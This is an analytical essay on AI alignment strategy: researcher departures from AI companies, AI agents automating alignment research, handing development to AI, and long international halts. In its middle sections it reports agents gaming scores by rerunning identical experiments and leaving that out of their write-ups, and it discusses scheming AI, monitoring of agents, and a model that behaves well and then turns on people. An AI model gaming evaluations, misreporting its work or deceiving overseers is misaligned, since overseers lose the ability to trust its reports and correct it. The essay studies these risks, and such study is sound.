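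Bengio is also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that doesn't scheme and that respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in the outcome when he asks people to resign, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Other researchers had already left. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike after earlier resignations, key people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. He stayed even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic has no plan to solve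 alignment for superintelligence (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026).

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger once managed, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they go on. Benton decided to join METR because he doubts there will be political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. His move shifts one person from safety research at a company to checking what companies do.

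The first argument for staying at a frontier AI company is that researchers may get more done there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* says that people inside may have stronger models, more compute, better information and stronger collaborators. It also says that someone can reduce risk in such a job even if the company as a whole is increasing it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that strengthening a company might itself be good if the company would act responsibly with very powerful AI, but warns that this can't be true of every company at once.

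Insiders also have influence over their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks such pressure has worked remarkably well for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing staff they can't easily replace. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. The two tactics depend on each other, because a threat to resign carries weight only if some people do resign, and only those who remain can make it. Those who stay may also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest.

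*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against staying, on the grounds that no company has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people and one more researcher is unlikely to change that. It adds that if a company does make an important discovery about alignment, its staff may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere. In that case, what they learned during a slowdown might help only their employer.

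Irving's position is the most useful of these because he considers what one more person adds in each place. He thinks that safety researchers at the companies have reached diminishing returns and that many should move to governments or nonprofits. He says researchers tend to believe that nobody else would pursue their agenda, but the company would probably take over some of their work, and they also have broad knowledge that a government could use. He adds, from his time at the AI Security Institute, that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He also says it would probably be bad if everyone left the companies at once.

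The shortage of senior people weakens his argument a little, because a company that replaces a departing researcher will often hire from the same small field. The outside world may then lose one person for each one it gains. The argument is stronger if the replacement is a retrained capability researcher, or if the company leaves the post empty and the work there really was worth less.

Irving has followed his own advice by cofounding Resolution, a nonprofit where he is chief scientist, because he doubts that the companies' methods will carry over to superintelligence. Resolution plans to combine theory with small experiments, to hire mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and to automate much of the work. It also wants to publish negative results, since a proof that some method fails could stop a company from relying on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*,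 by August 2026 Resolution had raised $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, merged with the research group Timaeus and grown to nearly 30 staff, and was looking for a chief operating officer. That is more than $5 million per person. Much of the money will go on compute, but the ratio is still what one would expect in a field where funding is easier to find than people to hire. Because of the merger, some of the staff were already doing alignment research.

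A researcher does not always have to work in only one kind of organization, though few people could hold all the posts Paul Christiano has held. He leads the Alignment Research Center, an independent group working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and from 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency.

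For most researchers, whether it is better to work inside or outside an AI company depends on the kind of delay they expect. If one company slows down alone and uses its lead for alignment research, someone who left the month before will miss their best chance to do that research. If governments slow every company together, researchers outside the companies have the same extra time as those inside, and those in government may help decide how long the slowdown lasts.

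## AI systems as the researchers

The shortage of experienced people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour to devise ways of correcting misbehaving models, while each AI agent working on the same problems cost about $4 an hour in model use. A company with enough compute can also start a thousand copies of an agent at once, whereas a new human researcher needs months of training.

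### From assistant to handoff

An AI assistant does parts of the research, such as writing code for an experiment that a person designed. A supervised AI researcher gets a question from a person, chooses its own methods, runs the experiments and writes up the results for the person to judge. In a handoff, people let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might automate alignment research in stages. Developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work, and check that the agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The agents and human researchers then study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, that model joins the workforce and helps to assess its successor. The steps between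 models have to be small enough for it to do so. People delegate more each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

By late 2026 the leading companies' AI systems were somewhere between assistants and supervised researchers. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents still rarely did high-level planning, and that OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

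The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

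Anthropic estimated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and they cover all its AI research. During one week in July, only about 6% of the compute for that research went to safety, or 12% counting only AI-driven research. Because safety's share is so small and the index doesn't report alignment research separately, Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research overall but a far smaller, or far larger, share of its alignment research.

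OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. They have not made human alignment researchers redundant at OpenAI, where documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

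### What a handoff requires

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research defines the last step more exactly. After a full handoff, AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. They also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist's bioweapon. If the systems turn out to be badly misaligned, people can no longer contain them. Greenblatt wants the systems to remain open to correction by some group of humans, who would still make the long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth.

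A handoff can also be partial. If AI systems were trustworthy in everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of systems was good enough to make them.

Greenblatt thinks the first trusted systems need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because systems that start inside it would move towards the bottom, with fewer flaws in each generation, whereas systems that start outside it could pass on worse flaws than their own. Staying equally reliable from one generation to the next isn't safe either. If every generation had a constant 95% chance of producing a sound successor, the chance of ten sound generations in a row would be about 60%.

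A system can have some of the three qualities and lack others. A well-meaning system might miss a flaw in its successor because it was bad at research, or notice the flaw and go ahead anyway because it overestimated how close a rival was.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into. Staying in it requires keeping each new generation trustworthy, which could take almost no extra effort or ten times as much effort as making it more capable. The leading developer's lead has to be long enough for this extra work, unless the AI systems find ways to buy more time. He guesses that, given a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month.

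That guess leaves out most of the difficulty, because a good start means that developers already have AI that isn't scheming and that works well on tasks nobody can check. Greenblatt thinks a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and would much prefer to buy time first. He considers it only because the alternatives he mentions, emulated human minds and a pause of several decades for human researchers, look harder to achieve.

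### Whether useful AI would already be too dangerous

It is hard to combine a slowdown with automated alignment research. AI can take over the hardest research only when it is about as capable as the best human researchers, and AI that capable could also automate capability research, which a slowdown is meant to postpone. If a freeze comes too early, the AI needed to do the alignment research won't exist. People would also have to trust the AI's findings before anyone has solved alignment, even though they need those findings to work out which AI to trust.

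Optimists reply that AI can be capable enough to help while still weak enough to manage. Greenblatt would hand off the work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no smarter than the top human experts. He expects such systems to be easier to oversee than smarter ones and less likely to scheme. They could still do a lot of research, because they might run more than 30 times faster than people. Before the handoff, developers would restrain any system they did not trust, for instance by monitoring its actions and limiting what it can access.

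Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) imagines the research being done by AI simulations of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist about alignment. The simulations would differ slightly, so that each might notice when another went wrong. One of them could still behave well for six months and then turn on people once it was in charge of building its successor. Clymer thinks people might be able to detect a plan like this, and that this problem is easier than keeping an AI reliable in conditions very unlike its training.

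Yudkowsky doubts that an AI can be capable enough to do the alignment research that matters and still be too weak to be dangerous. To find out whether a cleverer system is deceiving people, a researcher has to understand how people can be deceived, and an AI that understands this could use it to deceive them. On this view, an AI too weak to be dangerous could speed up the easier work, but it couldn't come up with the ideas that alignment research still lacks.

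Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. If a computer can grade the result, people can use an agent's work without trusting the agent very much. But the optimists' case also depends on AI being useful for research that a computer can't grade.

### Alignment research that a computer can grade

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a score of 0.97 would mean the strong model reached 79.4% using the weak model's labels.

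Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly.

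Chen and colleagues moved on to actual misbehaviour, choosing ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and giving in to users who try to trick the model. For each failure, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

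For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference in this study. But Wen and colleagues had found that agents did much better when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they all converged on a few approaches. So it is unclear how much guidance agents need, even when a computer grades their work.

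A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues is the most relevant to the plan of letting each model align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive much more reinforcement learning.

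These results weaken the first half of the dilemma, because a pause that started now would leave researchers with agents that can already do much of the work on known, measurable failures. They would have had no useful AI help in a 2023 pause. Somebody still has to discover the failures and work out how to measure them, and Wen and colleagues think designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck.

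### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to optimize. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days for each, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The original authors graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

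The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and the reviewers never accepted one either. The agents usually responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

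*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. The goal was to match a technique humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

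Newer models that probably did know the paper scored better but still didn't match its result, so models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Both original models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

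In the alignment work, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Rerunning is easy to catch if someone looks at the logs, but AI systems can't yet do all of that checking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether research agents could locate reward hacks, meaning tricks that raise a score without doing the task, and found that they weren't good enough at it. It also found that people still played a pivotal part in research with agents, above all in coming up with ideas.

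These studies go out of date quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the newest models, and the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The gap between graded and ungraded research may remain after all of these scores are out of date, because of how developers train AI.

### Why work that is hard to check may lag

Capability researchers can usually measure the results they want. They train a model, test it, change the training and test again, and an AI system can learn from the same process. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about how a powerful model would behave when it could do such harm. Experts disagree about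 these judgements, and may all be wrong in the same way.

Wei Dai, who has written for many years about the philosophical side of AI safety, made a broader version of the argument in an online discussion of how to reduce AI risk. Even if developers build aligned AI of roughly human ability, Dai argued, it might be far better at speeding up capability research than at the intellectual work that keeps the next generation safe, which includes philosophy, further alignment research and finding ways for people to cooperate. New chances to make serious mistakes would then come faster than the wisdom to avoid them. As a remedy, Dai suggested research on making AI better at philosophy.

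One reply was that wars and other conflicts come from competition over limited resources, not from a lack of philosophical progress. Dai answered that many modern wars are at least as much about ideology as about resources. Alignment research supports Dai's argument better than wars do, because some of its questions are plainly philosophical. Developers who want an AI to act in people's interests have to decide what counts as a person's interest when that person is confused or changes their mind, and no benchmark can settle that question.

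If AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research, alignment work that would have been finished in time can end up late. Suppose that, at human speed, capability researchers need ten more years to reach superintelligence and alignment researchers need six to be ready for it. The alignment work would be finished four years early. If AI made capability research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, superintelligence would arrive after one year, but the alignment work would take two. A one-year pause in capability research would close that gap, provided that alignment researchers could keep using the AI systems they had.

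Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the opposite. He thinks research on making AI trustworthy depends more on thinking, and less on compute, than capability research does. If AI makes thinking abundant while chips stay scarce, alignment research should benefit more. This is plausible for theory, but less so for experiments. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that progress on those may be slower than progress on capability.

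Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that looks finished but is wrong, even when no AI involved is scheming, than about slow progress, which would at least be visible. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

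The mistakes may also be correlated. If ten papers each had a one-in-three chance of wrongly clearing a model, and the chances were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in 59,000 cases. If all ten relied on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption had a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance of all ten being wrong would be at least one in ten. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and a human reader may not see which ones.

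Alignment researchers may not get a second try, since a bad enough failure might be irreversible, as Geoffrey Irving pointed out. In other sciences, researchers can recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, wrongly believed that a substance carried light waves, but their mistake did no permanent harm.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train AI for work of this kind. Developers could train it on related tasks that they can check, such as predicting the results of completed alignment experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for instance by having two AI systems argue until they reach a point that a person can decide. The first approach needs a way to confirm that the skill did carry over, which is the original problem. The second leaves people to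 combine many uncertain and related answers. Either approach could succeed, and Irving, one of the paper's authors, still plans to automate much of the work at Resolution.

### How fast people can follow

Until a handoff, people have to understand what the AI systems have found, and this limits progress however fast the AI becomes. Suppose a person needs one day to check research that would take people ten days to do. AI that works 30 times faster than people does the research in a third of a day, so research and checking together take a day and a third, which is seven and a half times faster than the original ten days. With AI that works a thousand times faster, the overall speedup is still just under ten times. If the remaining alignment research would take people 25 years, checking alone would take two and a half years, which is longer than any company's lead is likely to be.

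Anthropic already faces some of this pressure. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. One of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person.

People can check an AI's research only so fast, and a company racing its rivals can get around that limit by checking less or by handing the research over to the AI sooner. If every company slows down, people have more months to read the AI's work. This may be the most dependable benefit of a delay that begins once AI systems can do the research, because it doesn't require the AI to improve.

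Developers can also make the reading easier. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, which stopped it from inventing a justification afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring it on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. They also considered having an agent pick the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which papers they could safely skip.

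## Long halts that wait for better human researchers

Some people doubt that today's researchers or AI systems can solve alignment in time. Few people work on the problem, and AI that could do the hardest research may be too dangerous to build. They conclude that governments should halt AI until there are more capable researchers, either people whose intelligence biologists have raised or copies of human minds running on computers. One supporter of this view, arguing online with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, another five years of ordinary research would achieve little, and the best answer to the question Amodei remembers from 2023, about what anyone would do with the extra time, would be to produce more capable researchers.

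The argument works only if alignment is very hard, the halt lasts until the more capable people exist (probably decades), and those people use their abilities to make AI safe instead of building it sooner.

### What MIRI's treaty would forbid

MIRI has the most detailed plan for a halt of that length. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) described a scenario in which the world first builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and may then use it to impose a global moratorium. Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They concede that far more careful developers might succeed in automating alignment research, but like Yudkowsky they doubt it, and they call relying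 on it "an irresponsible gamble".

The treaty limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
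| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier that year, used about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing to any run that needs approval, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must keep it in a monitored facility.

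The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think a long halt would fail without it, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After ten more years at that rate, one H100 could match a training run at today's upper limit in less than half a day, and inspectors can't watch every chip in the world.

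### What alignment research could continue

The restrictions depend on what research leads to, whatever its purpose. Theory, tests of existing models and most interpretability research would probably stay legal, as long as they did not also make AI much more capable. Small experiments could continue without approval. For example, each of the half-hour experiments that Claude agents ran on misbehaving models would use less than a five-thousandth of the computation that triggers supervision, even on an H100 at full speed.

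New training methods would be harder to develop and use. Under the treaty, regulators could have classed RLHF as restricted research because it made models more useful as well as better behaved, and nobody could have used it in a larger training run until it was on the approved list. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the upper limit, but either the United States or China can veto an exception.

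AI assistants are a bigger problem for the treaty now than when MIRI wrote it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to police training, because existing models were not obviously capable of bringing superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that if AI could do much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would take more invasive monitoring. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A treaty signed today would therefore have to control the use of the same models that alignment researchers would want as assistants.

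### Who would end the halt

The treaty has no end date. An executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can change the rules only if all its members agree, so either government could keep the halt going after the other was ready to end it. The head of the technical body can impose urgent changes, but they lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. A country may leave on twelve months' notice, but it first has to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

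Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for resuming AI development to negotiation. The conditions they suggest are an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that can last for decades.

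These conditions for resuming do not include having abler researchers, although MIRI's supporters see such researchers as the most likely way to meet them. It seems right to treat abler researchers as a means rather than a condition. If ordinary researchers solved alignment in ten years, nobody would have to wait for enhanced ones, and if enhanced researchers failed to solve it, their existence would not be a reason to resume.

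AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, includes a halt among the options in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario mainly recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI down but let it advance under supervision. The follow-up post *Plan A* defines the alternative, Plan S, as an indefinite halt to all progress in frontier capability, intended to last at least a few years. Different versions of Plan S would end the halt after progress in alignment, or once people had lie detectors, emulated minds or enhanced intelligence. Lie detectors could help governments confirm that nobody was running a secret AI project.

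One reader proposed a stricter version in which governments would also destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. The reader guessed that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not restart the race immediately. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret AI project with 100,000 chips would have a bigger advantage if everyone else had given theirs up.

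### Enhancing human intelligence

The most promising biological route is germline engineering, which alters the genes a child starts life with. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought it could very likely raise the first generation's intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and fairly likely by three to six. About one person in 740 is now at least three standard deviations above average. The main doubt is whether the effects of helpful genes keep adding up as more are combined, or level off.

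Adults are harder to enhance. A participant called kman, who had helped write a post about editing adults' genes, now considers it "very overly optimistic". Scientists would need big breakthroughs in editing genes and in delivering the edits to the brain. Even then the gain might be small, because an adult brain has already fixed many of its connections and some genes may affect intelligence mostly during childhood. Brain implants are even more speculative. People have suggested linking several brains, or connecting a brain to a computer that does the calculations brains are bad at, but nobody in the discussion had good evidence that either would make someone a better thinker.

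These are guesses in a forum discussion, and several come from people who want the research to happen. One of them, kman, is starting an organisation to plan work on adult enhancement. Even if the guesses about embryos are right, the children would have to grow up before they could do research. kman expects germline engineering to work within the next couple of decades. If the first enhanced children were born in 2040, they would turn 25 in 2065.

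Kokotajlo had left enhancement out of Plan S partly because he saw it as one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with better public reasoning and good lie detectors. He had assumed it would produce a small group of exceptional people, but the supporter he was arguing with wanted to raise the whole population by three standard deviations. Kokotajlo replied that this would take at least two generations, or about 40 years, because most people would accept the technology only after the first enhanced children had grown up. He thought it very unlikely even within 60 years, and even if a ban on AI held for a century.

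His estimate is less of a problem for alignment research because the field has only about a thousand people. A few hundred exceptionally able ones could transform it, and that would take one generation. The wait of 40 years or more matters if voters and political leaders also need to become wiser before anyone can safely build superintelligence.

### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the task into scanning the brain and learning how its neurons work. A scan has to record how 86 billion neurons connect through 170 trillion synapses, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. No known method can do that in a living brain, so scientists would have to slice up the brain of someone who had died.

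Imaging one human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. A newer technique swells the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. With faster optics, this technique might take only 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

Learning how neurons work may be harder than scanning them. Scientists mapped the connections of the worm *C. elegans* nearly four decades ago and still can't emulate it faithfully. The best simulation reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn. A human emulation with the same limitation might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it would form no new memories, so it would be useless as a researcher. To fix this, scientists need to know how synapses change over hours and days. But the only microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue,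 so scientists can look at each synapse only once.

Progress on small brains is more encouraging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that if the small emulations succeed, the first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but that his date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts the first human emulation a few decades away.

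Powerful AI could greatly speed up work on emulation. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, the physical work would take at least about a year: 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and another 2 to 4 to scan a person. But a government that halts AI while it waits for emulation gives up that help, and could then shorten the slower timetable only by spending far more money.

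Emulations would also be expensive to run. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and think up to five times as fast as a person. At top speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000, compared with the $150 an hour earned by the human researchers who competed with Claude agents.

Some kinds of halt could block emulation altogether. If governments destroyed most of the world's chips, there would be little hardware left to run an emulation on. MIRI's treaty also allows restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a reason for such caution, arguing that scientists can't reach a complete emulation without first making partial ones, and that capability researchers could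 use those partial emulations to build dangerous AI.

### The exchange with Larsen

Thomas Larsen, who helped start the debate about buying time in 2022 and now works at AI Futures Project, has publicly argued with defenders of a shutdown. He would like to wait for emulation or enhancement "in a good world", but he prefers Plan A in the actual one.

One of Larsen's complaints is that MIRI's treaty has no good exit plan. A defender answered that the treaty sets up a body with the power to change the rules. That body can decide whether to change them once developers produce credible safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to build. By then, its members will know more than anyone does now. Larsen replied that if the body starts approving more capable AI, the world is back in something like Plan A. He would accept a safety case showing that people could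 contain an AI even if it were misaligned.

The treaty does have an exit, since it names who can lift the halt and suggests when. Larsen's stronger objection is that the treaty does little to help anyone reach that point, and that its research restrictions make reaching it harder. He wants alignment researchers to work on models that are as capable as possible at minimal risk. He says they need compute, money, talented people and clever AI assistants as well as calendar time.

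Another participant thought this exaggerated the harm. If government safety researchers needed more compute for an important experiment, they could apply to the international body, which could ask independent experts to check the request and then provide a data centre. A defender added that negotiating a treaty would take at least a year, probably longer, and by then AI would already be about as capable as it could safely be. Researchers could then spend years learning to use the assistants they had.

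That last argument has held up well. The agents of late 2026 can already do a good deal of alignment research when a computer can grade the results, and a halt could leave them in use. The application process is less reassuring, because MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China veto an exception. A government that suspected its rival of using safety research as cover would have good reason to use its veto.

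The defender also doubted that the two proposals really differ, since both begin by stopping the race and both would eventually allow superintelligence. A shutdown might be Plan A with two or three more steps, so arguing about the last steps now would be premature. Larsen agreed that politics wasn't his main reason for preferring Plan A. He thought that a shutdown was probably somewhat harder to achieve, but that it might appeal more to people who dislike technology, since Plan A would automate much of the economy before the handoff.

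His main reason is that agreements often collapsed in the war games he and his colleagues ran. A halt could produce a generation of enhanced researchers if the agreement lasts 40 years, but if it lasts only five, they will still be small children. Under Plan A, those five years could have produced better AI assistants and more alignment research. The proposals may start with the same treaty, but they differ in what researchers do in its first few years, which Larsen expects to matter most. The defender of a long halt, like MIRI, doubts that much more capable assistants would be safe to use.

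### Whether abler people would be more careful

Kokotajlo also worries that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He imagined a million slightly insane people with unsafe brain implants racing to build it in their basements. The supporter of enhancement replied that if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, people would probably never have noticed the danger, though they might still have built superintelligence eventually. The supporter therefore expected a world of much cleverer people to handle it better, and expected most of them to want to stop anyone who raced.

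Kokotajlo answered that intelligence and racing seem to go together today, since many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are very intelligent. This is weak evidence, because AI companies and alignment groups both hire for ability. But many people at those companies, such as Benton's former colleagues, already understand the danger and stay anyway. Cleverer people in their position would face the same choice. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, a more intelligent leader would still have good reason to race if the other country was racing.

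Higher intelligence would probably help more with alignment research itself, especially work that is hard to check, and it might help people find agreements that rivals can trust. It would also help anyone trying to break such an agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would make it very hard to detect. If enhanced people could find such an approach, one secret group could develop it even if most of them were cautious.

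Emulations would be easier to supervise than enhanced children, who will grow up and choose their own careers. A government could choose whom to copy, and nobody could hide the 10,000 chips involved. But according to the memo, emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. If scientists got the rules for learning slightly wrong, an emulation's personality could drift away from that of the person they chose, much as years of taking a drug can change someone's personality.

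## Where the work would be done

Enhanced children and emulated minds are probably decades away, so a delay that starts soon will depend on today's researchers and the AI systems that help them. What these researchers can do with the time depends largely on where they work. No existing institution provides everything they need: frontier models to study, enough compute to experiment on them, an employer who will accept unwelcome results, and a way to keep dangerous findings from spreading.

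### Four kinds of institution

Frontier companies are the only places where researchers can routinely study unreleased models, including copies saved partway through training. The companies also have enormous numbers of chips, but customers and capability researchers want them too, and safety got only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week the company measured. If an alignment researcher's results delayed a release, the company would lose money. The companies also hide their methods from rivals, and therefore from alignment researchers elsewhere, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says their security is far from good enough to keep out a hostile state.

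Nonprofits and universities have no frontier model to sell and can publish what they find, but they usually work on models that the companies have already released. They are also short of compute. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one top-of-the-line AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and of a full rack at more than $3 million. Resolution can afford some of these with its $160 million, but most university groups can't.

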